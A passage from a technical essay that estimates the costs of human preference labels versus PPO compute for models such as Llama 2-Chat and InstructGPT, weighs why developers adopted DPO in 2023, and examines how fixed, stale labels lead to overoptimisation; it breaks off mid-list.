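Pretraining all four sizes of Llama 2 took 3.3 million GPU-hours, or $6.6 million at the same $2 per GPU-hour. The preference comparisons may therefore have cost more than the compute for the final pretraining runs.

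### What would reverse the ranking?

Meta trained five versions of its policy, so comparing the cost of all 14 weeks of labels with that of a single PPO run exaggerates the difference. Dividing the label cost by five gives $1.6 million per version, which is a fairer comparison. The table shows how many 37-hour PPO runs would cost as much as the labels.

| GPUs | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of one run | Runs to equal all labels | Runs to equal one version's labels |
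|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | $2 | $18,000 | 436 | 87 |
| 1,000 | $2 | $73,000 | 109 | 22 |
| 1,000 | $4 | $147,000 | 55 | 11 |
| 4,000 | $2 | $293,000 | 27 | 5 |
| 4,000 | $4 | $587,000 | 14 | 3 |

PPO's computing cost could have exceeded the cost of labels, but only with a very large cluster or many failed runs. With 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each, Meta would have needed 22 full-length runs for one version before PPO cost as much as that version's share of the labels. Engineers could reach that number by tuning many settings on the full-size model, but they can do much of the tuning on smaller models or stop bad runs early. With 4,000 GPUs at $4 an hour each, three runs would be enough.

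The size of the batch matters just as much. At $5.64 per comparison, a run that costs $37,000 to $73,000 costs as much as 6,500 to 13,000 comparisons. Meta's first weekly batch, with 5,561 comparisons, cost about $31,000, less than one such run. Its last batch cost about $1.4 million. At the same price, Anthropic's weekly 4,400 comparisons would have cost $25,000. Since Anthropic also trained a new policy each week, it may well have spent more on computing than on labels.

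The ranking also depends on whether the labels come from people or a language model. At about five cents each, 1.4 million comparisons would cost as much as one $73,000 run. Human labels cost much more than that, but labels from a language model can be that cheap.

Collecting labels also takes longer than running PPO. Meta's labels arrived in weekly batches, and a PPO run took 11% to 22% of a week. A developer that left 1,000 reserved GPUs idle for a week while waiting for labels would waste $336,000, more than the cost of four long runs. A large company can use the GPUs for other work, so waiting probably costs the most for a small team with a dedicated cluster.

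### A check against OpenAI's papers

OpenAI's earlier projects bought far fewer labels, and their labelling and reinforcement learning costs were closer. Stiennon and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation model took about 320 GPU-days, or 7,680 GPU-hours, which would cost about $15,000 at $2 an hour. Their 64,832 comparisons took "thousands of labeler hours". The table uses a wage of $20 an hour and gives figures for two readings of "thousands".

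| Labeller hours | Time per comparison | Cost of labels | Price per comparison | Reinforcement learning runs of equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.9 minutes | $40,000 | $0.62 | 2.6 |
| 5,000 | 4.6 minutes | $100,000 | $1.54 | 6.5 |

Labels still cost more than one run, but a handful of runs would cost more than the labels. The labour estimate also leaves out the "significant researcher time" that Stiennon and colleagues spent on quality control. They considered the data collection so expensive that they skipped a baseline trained on an equivalent amount of high-quality human demonstrations.

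InstructGPT gives a similar result. OpenAI reported that PPO training of the 175-billion-parameter model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second sustained for a day. A GPU performing 100 trillion useful operations per second takes ten days to do that much work, so the PPO run would need 14,400 GPU-hours and cost about $29,000.

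*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports rankings for 33,000 prompts. If each ranking took ten minutes, at $20 an hour, the labour would cost $110,000, or nearly as much as four PPO runs. The ten minutes is a guess, and GPUs generate text less efficiently than the PPO estimate assumes, so the true ratio could be much closer to one.

In both projects, labels cost a few times as much as one PPO run. The gap is much larger for Llama 2-Chat because Meta bought far more labels at a higher price, so it doesn't show that PPO was unusually cheap there.

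### What PPO costs besides GPU-hours

A price per GPU-hour doesn't reflect several of PPO's difficulties, starting with memory. Standard training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for a model it updates, while a model that only makes predictions needs about two bytes per parameter. Suppose that every network has 70 billion parameters and that PPO uses separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, as Meta did.

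| Network | Memory with PPO | Memory with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, updated | 1.12 TB | 1.12 TB |
| Critic, updated | 1.12 TB | Not needed |
| Reference policy | 0.14 TB | 0.14 TB |
| Two reward models | 0.28 TB | Not needed |
| **Total** | **2.66 TB** | **1.26 TB** |
| **Minimum number of 80 GB GPUs** | **34** | **16** |

These minimums leave no room for the data being processed, so real systems need more. A developer can use a smaller critic or smaller reward models, but may lose accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, critic and reward model the same size. They gave the critic its own parameters because its early updates could otherwise damage the policy.

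The estimate for Llama 2-Chat is uncertain. If Meta had used only the minimum of 34 GPUs, a 37-hour run would have cost about $2,500.

Generating answers is another difficulty. Meta used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only part of the model and fetches the rest when needed. This works well for training, which processes a whole answer in one pass. Generation needs a separate pass for every token, and the average answer in Meta's comparisons had 234 tokens, so the GPUs spent most of their time fetching weights. Touvron and colleagues report that generation became about 20 times slower. They fixed this by assembling the full model on each machine before generation and freeing the memory afterwards.

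Without the fix, computing would have cost much more. Suppose generation took half of the 330 seconds per iteration after the fix, and would have taken 20 times as long before it. Each iteration would then have lasted almost an hour, and a run would have taken 8 to 16 days and cost $385,000 to $770,000 on 1,000 GPUs. The saving came mostly from having engineers who could find and solve the problem. A team without them would have to use the slower system or pay to hire some.

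PPO also has many settings to tune. Meta chose one KL weight for its two smaller models and half that weight for its two larger ones. It rescaled the reward scores to keep training stable, set a threshold for when the safety score overrides the helpfulness score, and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. A small bug can also ruin a run, as OpenAI's 2019 sign error, described earlier, shows. Touvron and colleagues do not say how many runs failed or were used only for tuning, so m in the cost formula is unknown for Llama 2-Chat.

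For a small team, salaries may be the largest part of PPO's cost. Two engineers who each earn $300,000 a year and spend six months building a reliable system cost $300,000, as much as four long runs on 1,000 GPUs. If the team buys 4,400 comparisons a round at $5.64 each, labels would take 12 rounds to cost as much as the engineering. At Meta's average of about 101,000 comparisons a week, they would cost more than the engineering within a week. A team that uses free public comparisons pays nothing for labels, so PPO is its main expense from the start.

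### Why later labels buy less

The price per label understates how the cost of upkeep grows, because later labels usually contain less information. If a labeller agrees with the majority with probability a, and the developer initially has no idea which answer the majority prefers, one label carries

$$I(a) = 1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits of information about the majority's choice. A labeller who always agrees with the majority supplies one bit. A labeller who guesses supplies none.

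| Agreement with the majority | Bits per label | Labels needed for one bit | Cost of one bit at $5.64 a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 | $11 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 3.6 | $20 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 | $48 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 | $194 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 138 | $780 |

When agreement falls from 80% to 60%, a developer needs about ten times as many labels to get the same information. Near 50% agreement, the information per label is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from 50%, so halving that distance means the developer needs about four times as many labels.

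Meta's results fit this pattern, though Meta does not report agreement with the majority for each batch. Near-ties became more common as Llama 2-Chat improved. In Meta's final evaluation, agreement between raters on helpfulness ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was near the bottom of that range when the models were similar in quality, as with the largest Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT.

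Annotators also had more to read in later comparisons. The two answers together averaged about 706 tokens in the first batch and 1,267 in the last, an increase of 79%. If the price of a comparison rose in proportion to its length while agreement fell from 80% to 60%, one bit would cost about 17 times as much at the end as at the start. But Meta's annotators became faster with practice, which would offset part of the increase.

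Some bits are worth more than others, so counting them is an incomplete measure of what labels are worth. Knowing which of two almost equally good answers people prefer is of little use, since choosing the wrong one does little harm. A pair's label can be very valuable if it shows that the reward model overrates a new kind of answer, and labellers may agree easily on such a pair even when most other pairs are close. So a developer can get more from its budget by looking for pairs that the reward model probably gets wrong than by labelling random ones.

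In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study the related question of how a researcher should divide a fixed budget between exact answers and cheaper judgements of which of two AI outputs is closer to the truth. In their analysis, the judgements are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their cost, and some exact answers are always necessary. Their method estimates statistical quantities and does not train reward models, but the same test of information against cost applies to each new batch of comparisons.

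Extra labels of the same quality also have diminishing returns. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and found that doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. The first doubling required 8,000 more labels and the last required 32,000. If the same trend held for Llama 2-Chat, which is far outside the tested range, the next 1.1 points would cost another $8 million.

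Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by about 1.8 points, a larger gain than doubling the data gave. Reward model training is cheap, so a larger reward model may be a better use of money than more labels of the same kind, even though it increases the memory and time PPO needs. It cannot replace fresh labels entirely, because these tests measured accuracy on familiar kinds of answer. Meta found that its reward models were still improving with more data after 14 batches.

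### The prices of human and AI labels

Labelling companies rarely publish what they charge per comparison, and most of the available prices are old. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) used 2023 list prices to estimate the cost of comparing two summaries. Google Cloud charged $90 to $129 per thousand 50-word units classified by people, so a 304-word comparison cost $0.67. GPT-4 cost $0.06 for the same task, including a short explanation of its choice and a second judgement with the summaries in reverse order, to cancel out the model's preference for one position. Lee and colleagues note that they left out the cost of training human labellers, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the AI labeller.

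Google's rate gives a second estimate for Llama 2-Chat. An average comparison had about 1,033 tokens, or some 775 words, which would cost $1.70. All 1.4 million comparisons would then cost $2.4 million, less than a third of Lambert's figure. The $1.70 is probably too low, because Meta's annotators wrote prompts and held live conversations as well as classifying text. Even $2.4 million would pay for 33 of the most expensive PPO runs in the original estimate.

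At $0.06 each, AI labels for all of Meta's comparisons would cost about $85,000, close to the cost of one long PPO run. Longer conversations would raise that figure, and lower model prices would reduce it. If a current model charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the summary comparison that Lee and colleagues priced would cost 0.7 cents. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each judgement instead of 61, the cost would rise to 3.5 cents, cancelling most of the saving from cheaper tokens.

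The most recent information on the cost of human labels is about contracts. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book updated in 2026, gives about $500,000 over six weeks as an example of a smaller contract. At $5.64 each, that would buy about 89,000 comparisons, but a developer cannot expect to use all of them. Lambert says that more of the early batches tend to be thrown out because of quality problems, and that the aim is for the data to visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. If a third of the labels are unusable, the price of each usable label rises from $5.64 to $8.46.

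The contracts also make it hard to buy labels only when a reward model needs them. According to Lambert, buyers must reserve labellers for subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks in advance, and cannot always postpone the work. If the training system is not ready when the data arrives, the comparisons can go stale before anyone uses them. He thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on comparisons that never contribute to a final model.

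### What laboratories spend on human data

AI companies' total spending on human data has grown quickly, but published figures rarely separate comparisons from other kinds of data. Forbes, as quoted by Interconnects, reported that Scale AI's annualised revenue rose from about $250 million in early 2022 to $750 million in late 2023, and attributed the growth to demand for RLHF. Bloomberg later reported revenue of about $870 million for 2024 and an expected $2 billion for 2025.

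Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* notes that by the time of Llama 3.1, leading developers needed fewer human-written example answers, because the best models were more reliable than people on most topics. They still needed preference and evaluation data. A Lambert post copied on the website Personal Learnings estimates that Meta spent at least $10 million to $20 million on preference data for one final model, but the estimate is based on the Llama 2 figures and rumours.

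Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, quote Bloomberg's figures and estimate that human data cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They added up the revenue of major labelling companies and compared it with the cost of training leading models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The ratio is probably too high for the comparison here, because the revenue includes all customers and all kinds of labelling, while the computing cost covers only the final training runs, not experiments.

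Their individual examples also concern a different kind of data. They estimate that 600 expert annotations for SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, cost $60,000 and the computing cost $360. That is $100 per annotation, about 18 times the estimated price of a Llama 2-Chat comparison. An annotation with a checkable answer stays correct as the policy changes, so the developer can keep using it until the policy has nothing left to learn from it.

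## Did labelling costs or PPO itself make offline methods attractive in 2023?

Labelling costs and the difficulty of PPO both made offline methods attractive, but they affected different choices. PPO's difficulty is the best-documented reason for choosing DPO as the training algorithm. The cost of human labels better explains why groups without large budgets trained on fixed datasets, whichever algorithm they used. Developers' explanations from 2023 give little direct support to the narrower historical claim that the *recurring* cost of labelling, more than PPO, made methods such as DPO attractive. Meta's decisions for Llama 3 in 2024 count against that claim for large companies.

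### What each explanation predicts

Developers may have turned to offline methods in 2023 to escape PPO, a complicated algorithm that often failed, or to stop paying for newly labelled comparisons every round. The two explanations predict differences in what developers did, as well as in the reasons they gave.

| Situation | If PPO was the main obstacle | If the labelling bill was the main obstacle |
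|---|---|---|
| A developer can afford fresh labels | It switches to DPO and keeps buying labels | It has no reason to leave PPO |
| A developer has a free, fixed dataset | It chooses DPO over PPO | It could use either algorithm |
| Adoption takes off | Soon after a simpler algorithm appears | When a cheap dataset appears |
| Reinforcement learning returns | When the software gets easier to run | When a reward needs no human labels |

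### Two separate choices

Developers choose an algorithm separately from deciding whether to refresh the comparisons, and systems exist for all four combinations of PPO or DPO with fixed or fresh data. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) released *UltraFeedback*, a large dataset of AI judgements, and used it to train a chat model, UltraLM-13B-PPO, with PPO. Two other open models, Zephyr and Tülu 2, were trained on the same dataset with DPO. Meta's Llama 3 combined DPO with fresh human labels.

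| | Fixed comparisons | Refreshed comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| **PPO** | UltraLM-13B-PPO; the PPO baseline in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments | OpenAI's summarisation models of 2019 and 2020; Anthropic's 2022 assistant; the last stage of Llama 2-Chat |
| **DPO** | Rafailov and colleagues' own models; Zephyr; Tülu 2 | Llama 3 |

InstructGPT, which was only partly iterated, falls between the columns of the top row.

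People often treated the algorithm and the data as one choice. In the lecture slides *Life after DPO*, Lambert (2024) calls DPO and PPO very different optimisers but adds that the contrast is "not really online vs offline RL". Isolating the effect of the algorithm requires comparing systems in the same column of the table. Zephyr and Llama 2-Chat, the comparison that drew most attention in 2023, differ in both algorithm and data.

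### The reasons given for inventing DPO

Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF as complex, often unstable and computationally demanding. They present DPO as stable and computationally light, with no sampling during training and little hyperparameter tuning.

One experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization* shows how hard it was to get PPO working outside the large companies. The paper tested a PPO model from a well-known open-source project, trained on Anthropic's public comparisons, but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it did better than Pythia-2.8B, a base model with no training on human preferences.

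They also trace PPO's instability to a specific cause. Using the constant Z(x) from the derivation of DPO, they rewrite the RLHF objective for a prompt x as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The middle term is a kind of average score for answers to that prompt, weighted towards the better ones. It depends only on the prompt, so omitting it does not change which policy is best but can make training much noisier.

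Suppose answers to an easy prompt score 5 or 6, and answers to a hard prompt score −1 or 0. Without a correction for the prompt, an update raises the probability of even the worse answer to the easy prompt, and never raises the probability of the better answer to the hard one. These errors cancel over many samples, but a single batch has only a few. Subtracting each pair's average, 5.5 for the easy prompt and −0.5 for the hard one, leaves +0.5 for the better answer and −0.5 for the worse answer to both prompts.

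PPO's critic has to learn this correction, and Rafailov and colleagues say the critic can be difficult to train. Some earlier projects instead estimated the correction roughly, using the score of one human-written answer. DPO needs no estimate because the correction cancels when it compares two answers to the same prompt. Fresh labels would not have solved this problem, so it is a reason to avoid PPO whatever labels cost.

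The main text of the DPO paper makes no argument about the price of labels. Rafailov and colleagues say that people often find it easier to compare answers than to write expert examples, but this applies equally to PPO and DPO. They come closest to a labelling motive when they remark that practitioners would like to reuse public datasets instead of gathering new preferences. They do not list this as an advantage over PPO, and their PPO baseline learned from the same fixed comparisons as DPO.

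Direct Preference Optimization doesn't mention labelling costs, but that is weak evidence that they didn't matter. The paper used summarisation comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, dialogue comparisons from Anthropic, and movie reviews labelled by an automatic classifier. Other people had already paid for the human labels, so the project didn't have to pay for them.

### Zephyr and Tülu 2: free labels and a simpler algorithm

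Zephyr-7B is a chat model that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, built on Mistral 7B. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) gave both kinds of reason for their method in *Zephyr*. They pointed out that it needs no human annotation, no sampling during fine-tuning and only a few hours of training. They also said that collecting human feedback carefully often comes at "enormous cost at scale", and gave Llama 2-Chat as an example.

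"Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment" lists "no human annotation" and "no sampling" as advantages over approaches such as PPO. Only the lack of sampling comes from DPO. Human annotation is unnecessary because GPT-4 does the labelling, and PPO can use GPT-4 labels equally well.

The saving on labels was still much larger than the saving on computing. Zephyr used one pair of answers for each of about 64,000 prompts. At the estimated price of Llama 2-Chat's comparisons, that many human labels would have cost about $360,000. A four-hour run on Zephyr's 16 GPUs would cost about $130 at $2 per GPU-hour. Hugging Face could have paid for many failed PPO runs for less than the price of the human labels, though engineers' time would have added to the cost of those runs.

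A month later, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, followed Zephyr's recipe to train Tülu 2, a set of models based on Llama 2. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) list several ways to do RLHF, including PPO and rejection sampling, and say they chose DPO "due to the simplicity of its implementation". To their surprise, the settings for Zephyr's 7-billion-parameter model also worked at 70 billion parameters. That run took about seven days on a 512-core TPU system.

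Ivison and colleagues' choice of DPO suggests that PPO itself, rather than labelling costs, made offline methods attractive. UltraFeedback was free, so they could have used PPO without paying more for labels, but they chose DPO because it was easier to implement.

The models' success is harder to interpret. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat scored 6.86. The two differed in base model, algorithm, source of labels and whether anyone had refreshed the labels. GPT-4 also graded MT-Bench, so it was judging models trained on its own preferences. Tunstall and colleagues tested four versions of their recipe, with and without DPO, but none used PPO.

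Xwin-LM, an open model trained with PPO on AI feedback, is a closer comparison. Zephyr beat the 7-billion-parameter Xwin-LM on MT-Bench by 7.34 to 6.19, but had a newer base model. At 70 billion parameters, both Tülu 2 and Xwin-LM started from Llama 2. On AlpacaEval, which also uses GPT-4 as judge, Ivison and colleagues report 95.1% for the DPO-trained Tülu 2 and 95.8% for Xwin-LM. A group with enough PPO expertise could therefore get a similar score from AI feedback without DPO.

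### The case for the labelling explanation

Developers who could not afford even one round of human labels would not have cited the price of later rounds as a reason for choosing DPO. They compared only methods that worked with the data they had. Because those methods all used the same fixed dataset, the lack of fresh labels seemed to be part of the research problem rather than the result of a shortage of money. DPO suited that problem well, and "offline" became the name of a type of method.

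Cui and colleagues support this account. They say many factors held back the use of feedback in open-source models, but that "the first and primary issue is *data*". Money, time and knowledge limited human labelling, so the available datasets were small or covered only a few tasks. The quoted wording comes from the 2024 conference version of their paper and may partly reflect hindsight.

UltraFeedback replaced human labellers with GPT-4. It collected about 64,000 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and used GPT-4 to score every answer for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed the instruction. This produced about 340,000 comparison pairs. The largest human-labelled dataset in the paper's comparison, Anthropic's helpfulness data, had 118,000.

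The dataset did not solve the staleness problem. Its answers came from a pool of other models, so the comparisons were off-policy for Zephyr and Tülu 2 from the start. Both projects trained on them once and did not collect new ones.

The timing also fits the labelling explanation. Rafailov and colleagues released DPO in May 2023, but Zephyr, the first popular model to use it, appeared in October, the same month as UltraFeedback. Developers who needed only a simpler algorithm could have switched sooner. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that people took until about autumn to find the right data and settings.

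DPO's training settings are a competing explanation for the delay. DPO needs a surprisingly low learning rate, which is the size of each training step. Zephyr's was 0.0000005, a fortieth of the rate for its supervised fine-tuning. Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* says that DPO needs unusual settings and may also need special data such as UltraFeedback. Since developers found the settings and the dataset at about the same time, we cannot tell from the delay which mattered more.

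Nathan Lambert suspected a data problem even before DPO became popular. In a June 2023 essay quoted in *Lessons from Nathan Lambert*, his best guess for why so few RLHF models had come out was a "strong need for matching distributions". He apparently meant that the answers being compared have to resemble those of the model in training. If so, he was pointing to the need for on-policy data, which makes labelling a recurring cost.

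Teams buying labels faced barriers besides price. Lambert says in *Preference Data* that labelling companies favour customers with large budgets or influential brands, so a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. A team also needs its training and evaluation systems ready before the first batch arrives. If early batches fail to improve the model, the contract still runs, and the team has to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model it does not trust. Repeated labelling rounds therefore take engineering skill, and a group that found PPO too difficult might have found them difficult as well.

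This case is a strong explanation of why open-model groups used fixed datasets, but it is weaker support for the claim about *recurring* costs. Cui and colleagues complain that human datasets are too small and too narrow, not that they go out of date. Tunstall and colleagues object to the total cost of careful human feedback. A free dataset avoids both initial and recurring labelling costs, so its popularity cannot show which of them deterred people. Better evidence would be a group that chose DPO because it could pay for one batch of labels but not several, and none of these accounts describes such a group.

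### PPO also runs on a fixed dataset

The main objection to the labelling explanation is that PPO can also use a reward model trained once on old or free comparisons, so teams don't need DPO to save on labels.

Cui and colleagues did this with UltraFeedback. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on their AI labels and several public human datasets, then ran 80 iterations of PPO with 512 answers in each, a total of about 41,000. On three benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge, the policy's average win rate rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. On a sample of 266 pairs, human judges gave the trained policy an average win rate of 64.3%, compared with 67.3% from GPT-4.

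A shortage of labels could even be a reason to prefer PPO. DPO learns only from prompts that come with a labelled pair of answers. With PPO, the reward model can score new answers to any prompt, as it did for the 31,000 unlabelled prompts in InstructGPT's PPO stage. Rafailov and colleagues note that their PPO baseline also used extra Reddit posts without labels, though DPO still did better in their tests. But a developer whose only problem was expensive labels would have had no obvious reason to give up PPO.

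Defenders of the labelling explanation can answer that staleness does the most damage when PPO is run on a fixed dataset. Wolf and colleagues' first-round policies, described earlier, collapsed under a fixed reward model. An engineer who saw such a collapse might have blamed PPO instead of the outdated reward model. If so, some of PPO's reputation for instability came from not refreshing the labels.

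Labelling costs probably made offline methods attractive to some projects, but nobody has measured how often. Fresh labels would not remove the noise that Rafailov and colleagues describe, which would remain even with a perfect reward model. Nor would they reduce the memory PPO needs or the work of building a system that samples during training. Cui and colleagues' run shows that a short period of PPO can succeed with a fixed reward model. Their policy wrote 41,000 answers. In Anthropic's experiment, two reward models trained on separate halves of the data agreed for about the first 150,000 answers. The models and data were too different for that figure to serve as a limit, but both results suggest that staleness takes time to become serious.

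### Llama 3: DPO with fresh labels

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat with PPO and 14 weekly batches of comparisons. It could afford to keep both for its next model, but it chose to drop only PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new human preference labels.

Each round had the same main steps:

1. Annotators compared two answers from two different models and rated how much better the preferred one was. For some prompts, they also edited the preferred answer to improve it, which gave Meta three ranked answers.
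2. Meta trained a reward model on all the preference data collected so far, leaving out pairs with similar answers.
3. For each prompt, it sampled typically 10 to 30 answers from the latest model and used the reward model to pick the best.
4. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on these answers, together with synthetic examples and a small amount of human-curated data.
5. It trained the result with DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons.

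Meta therefore still did nearly all of the upkeep. In every round, it paid annotators, retrained a reward model and generated many answers. DPO removed the critic and the need to sample during policy training, but Meta still used the reward model to choose answers for fine-tuning.

Meta's stated reasons for using DPO were about the algorithm. It says it tried on-policy algorithms such as PPO and found that DPO needed less computing for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. It also says it preferred a relatively simple procedure because more complex reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters, nearly six times as many as the largest Llama 2, so PPO's additional networks would have been a much heavier burden.

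Meta's process depended more on recent comparisons for DPO than for the reward model. Meta trained the reward model on every batch but trained DPO mainly on the most recent ones, collected using the best models from earlier rounds. Meta explains that these comparisons were closer to the answers of the policy it was training. Because it relied on new comparisons for DPO, Meta is unlikely to have chosen the method to avoid buying them.

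Meta cites the cost of human annotation as a reason to use synthetic coding data, not as a reason to use DPO. It says intensive annotation could in theory fix the model's weaknesses in coding, but synthetic data does so at lower cost and larger scale. Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples for supervised fine-tuning. It could therefore spend less on human annotation whether it chose PPO or DPO.

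DPO also had problems. Meta found that the model could repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers contained the same formatting tokens, which DPO made both more and less probable. Meta excluded those tokens from the loss. It also added a term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer probable, because DPO can raise that answer relative to the rejected one while making both less likely.

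Meta's use of DPO for Llama 3 shows that a developer could find the method attractive while still paying for regular labelling. This is strong evidence about Meta but weaker evidence about 2023, because Meta made its choice after open-model groups had spent months learning how to use DPO, and it had far more money for labels than they did.

### Accounts from 2024 to 2026

Practitioners' later accounts give different reasons for different developers. Most of the available accounts come from Lambert, a co-author of the Zephyr and Tülu 2 papers. He has first-hand knowledge of the open-model groups, but he is not an independent source on their motives, and he doesn't have the same knowledge of OpenAI or Anthropic.

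In *Lecture 6*, Lambert calls DPO a breakthrough in making RLHF accessible. He says that when it came out, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most "aligned" open models had only supervised fine-tuning. That mostly supports the PPO explanation, although poor data could also have caused those struggles. *Direct-alignment algorithms*, a chapter in the Manning edition of Lambert's book, is clearer. It says that direct methods such as DPO use "literally the same data" as RLHF, and that their advantages are simpler code, less computing and easier experiments.

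In his chapter on preference data, Lambert says that getting the most out of human data takes several rounds of training and hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. For this and related reasons, many new teams leave out human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Labelling costs therefore help explain why teams choose cheaper data, but not why they would choose a particular algorithm, since a ready-made reward model is useful for PPO or rejection sampling and standard DPO doesn't need one.

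*Tulu 3* (2024), the successor to Tülu 2, fits both explanations. It describes models of up to 405 billion parameters trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. The Allen Institute for AI ran reinforcement learning on very large models once the reward no longer depended on human comparisons, as we would expect if labelling costs had been the obstacle. But it kept DPO for the stage that did use comparisons, as we would expect if the obstacle had been PPO itself. Its engineers also had another year of experience by then, so cheaper rewards may not have been the only reason for the return to reinforcement learning.

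## What is lost when the labels are never refreshed?

A developer who never refreshes the labels usually gets a worse policy, and switching from PPO to DPO does not avoid the problem. Offline DPO uses neither fresh answers from the policy nor fresh judgements of those answers. Experiments show that fresh answers recover part of the loss even when the judge is a model trained on the old labels, so a developer can recover that part with compute instead of new labels. A fixed dataset can be enough for a first round of training if its preferred answers are better than the policy's own.

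### Why DPO does not escape staleness

DPO fits its implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), to comparisons of old answers. Because the same network is both the policy and the reward, an error in the implicit reward is also an error in how often the policy generates the answer. In PPO, the reward model is separate, and its errors do harm once the policy starts generating overrated answers.

The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two compared answers change relative to each other, not on where the rest of the probability goes. Suppose a policy starts with equal probabilities for answers A and B, and the labeller prefers A. The table shows two possible results of training with β = 0.1.

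| | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.693 |
| First result | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.585 |
| Second result | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 0.585 |

Both policies make A ten times as probable as B, so they have the same loss. But the second policy almost never writes A. Nearly all its answers are ones that no labeller compared, and they may be good or terrible. PPO would sample those answers, score them and apply the KL penalty. The scores might be wrong, but the penalty would still discourage moving so far from the reference policy.

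In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) show that this problem is general. A dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible answers, so many policies can minimise the loss equally well, and some of them strongly favour answers outside the data. They also used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train a small network on a single comparison. IPO and SLiC use the same probability ratios as DPO but in different loss formulas. All three methods moved substantial probability to some sequences outside the data and made the compared sequences less likely.

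Moving probability to unseen answers can also be useful. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers whose features lie along a straight line, where the best answer is at one end and is missing from the data. If labellers prefer the middle answer to the one at the other end, DPO can rank the missing answer higher still. As in the earlier length example, this extrapolation fails if quality peaks partway along the line.

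### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues tested how far DPO can optimize a model on fixed labels. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 project, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

The win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, much like the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' curves. When the KL constraint was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The decline began before the models had seen any example twice, so repetition cannot explain it.

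The formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. However, a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence fitted about as well as their formula, so the results support a rise and then a fall in win rate more firmly than they support any exact formula.

The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Smaller models also relied more on answer length. Correcting for length changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop overoptimisation, so the models must have exploited other features too.

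Among models of the same size, the usual training statistics (the loss and the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs by implicit reward) had almost no relation to win rate. A developer who uses DPO therefore still has to pay for independent evaluation of new answers, because training can look successful while the answers get worse.

Every run in this experiment used the same fixed labels. The results show that DPO can deteriorate on old comparisons, but not how much fresh labels would have helped.

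### Fresh answers with old labels

The experiment by Tang and colleagues, introduced earlier, used a preference model trained on the offline policy's data to rank the online policy's new answers. It covered four public datasets on summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and user comparisons of chatbots, each relabelled by an 11-billion-parameter gold model. The policies and preference models had 770 million parameters, and both the online and offline arms used the IPO loss.

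The online policies reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The gap in peaks was clearest for summaries and helpfulness. Tuning is unlikely to explain the online policies' advantage, because the researchers tried many settings for the offline policies but only one for the online policies.

They then tested five possible explanations for the gap:

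- **The online policy sees a wider range of answers.** The researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline policy on them. This barely helped, except on the chatbot comparisons, where it nearly closed the gap.
- **The answers in the original data are too poor.** Replacing them with pairs from a finished online policy did not help. The new offline policy was only slightly better than the supervised model.
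- **The preference model is a better judge than the offline policy.** It was more accurate, but offline policies that ranked pairs more accurately did not write better answers.
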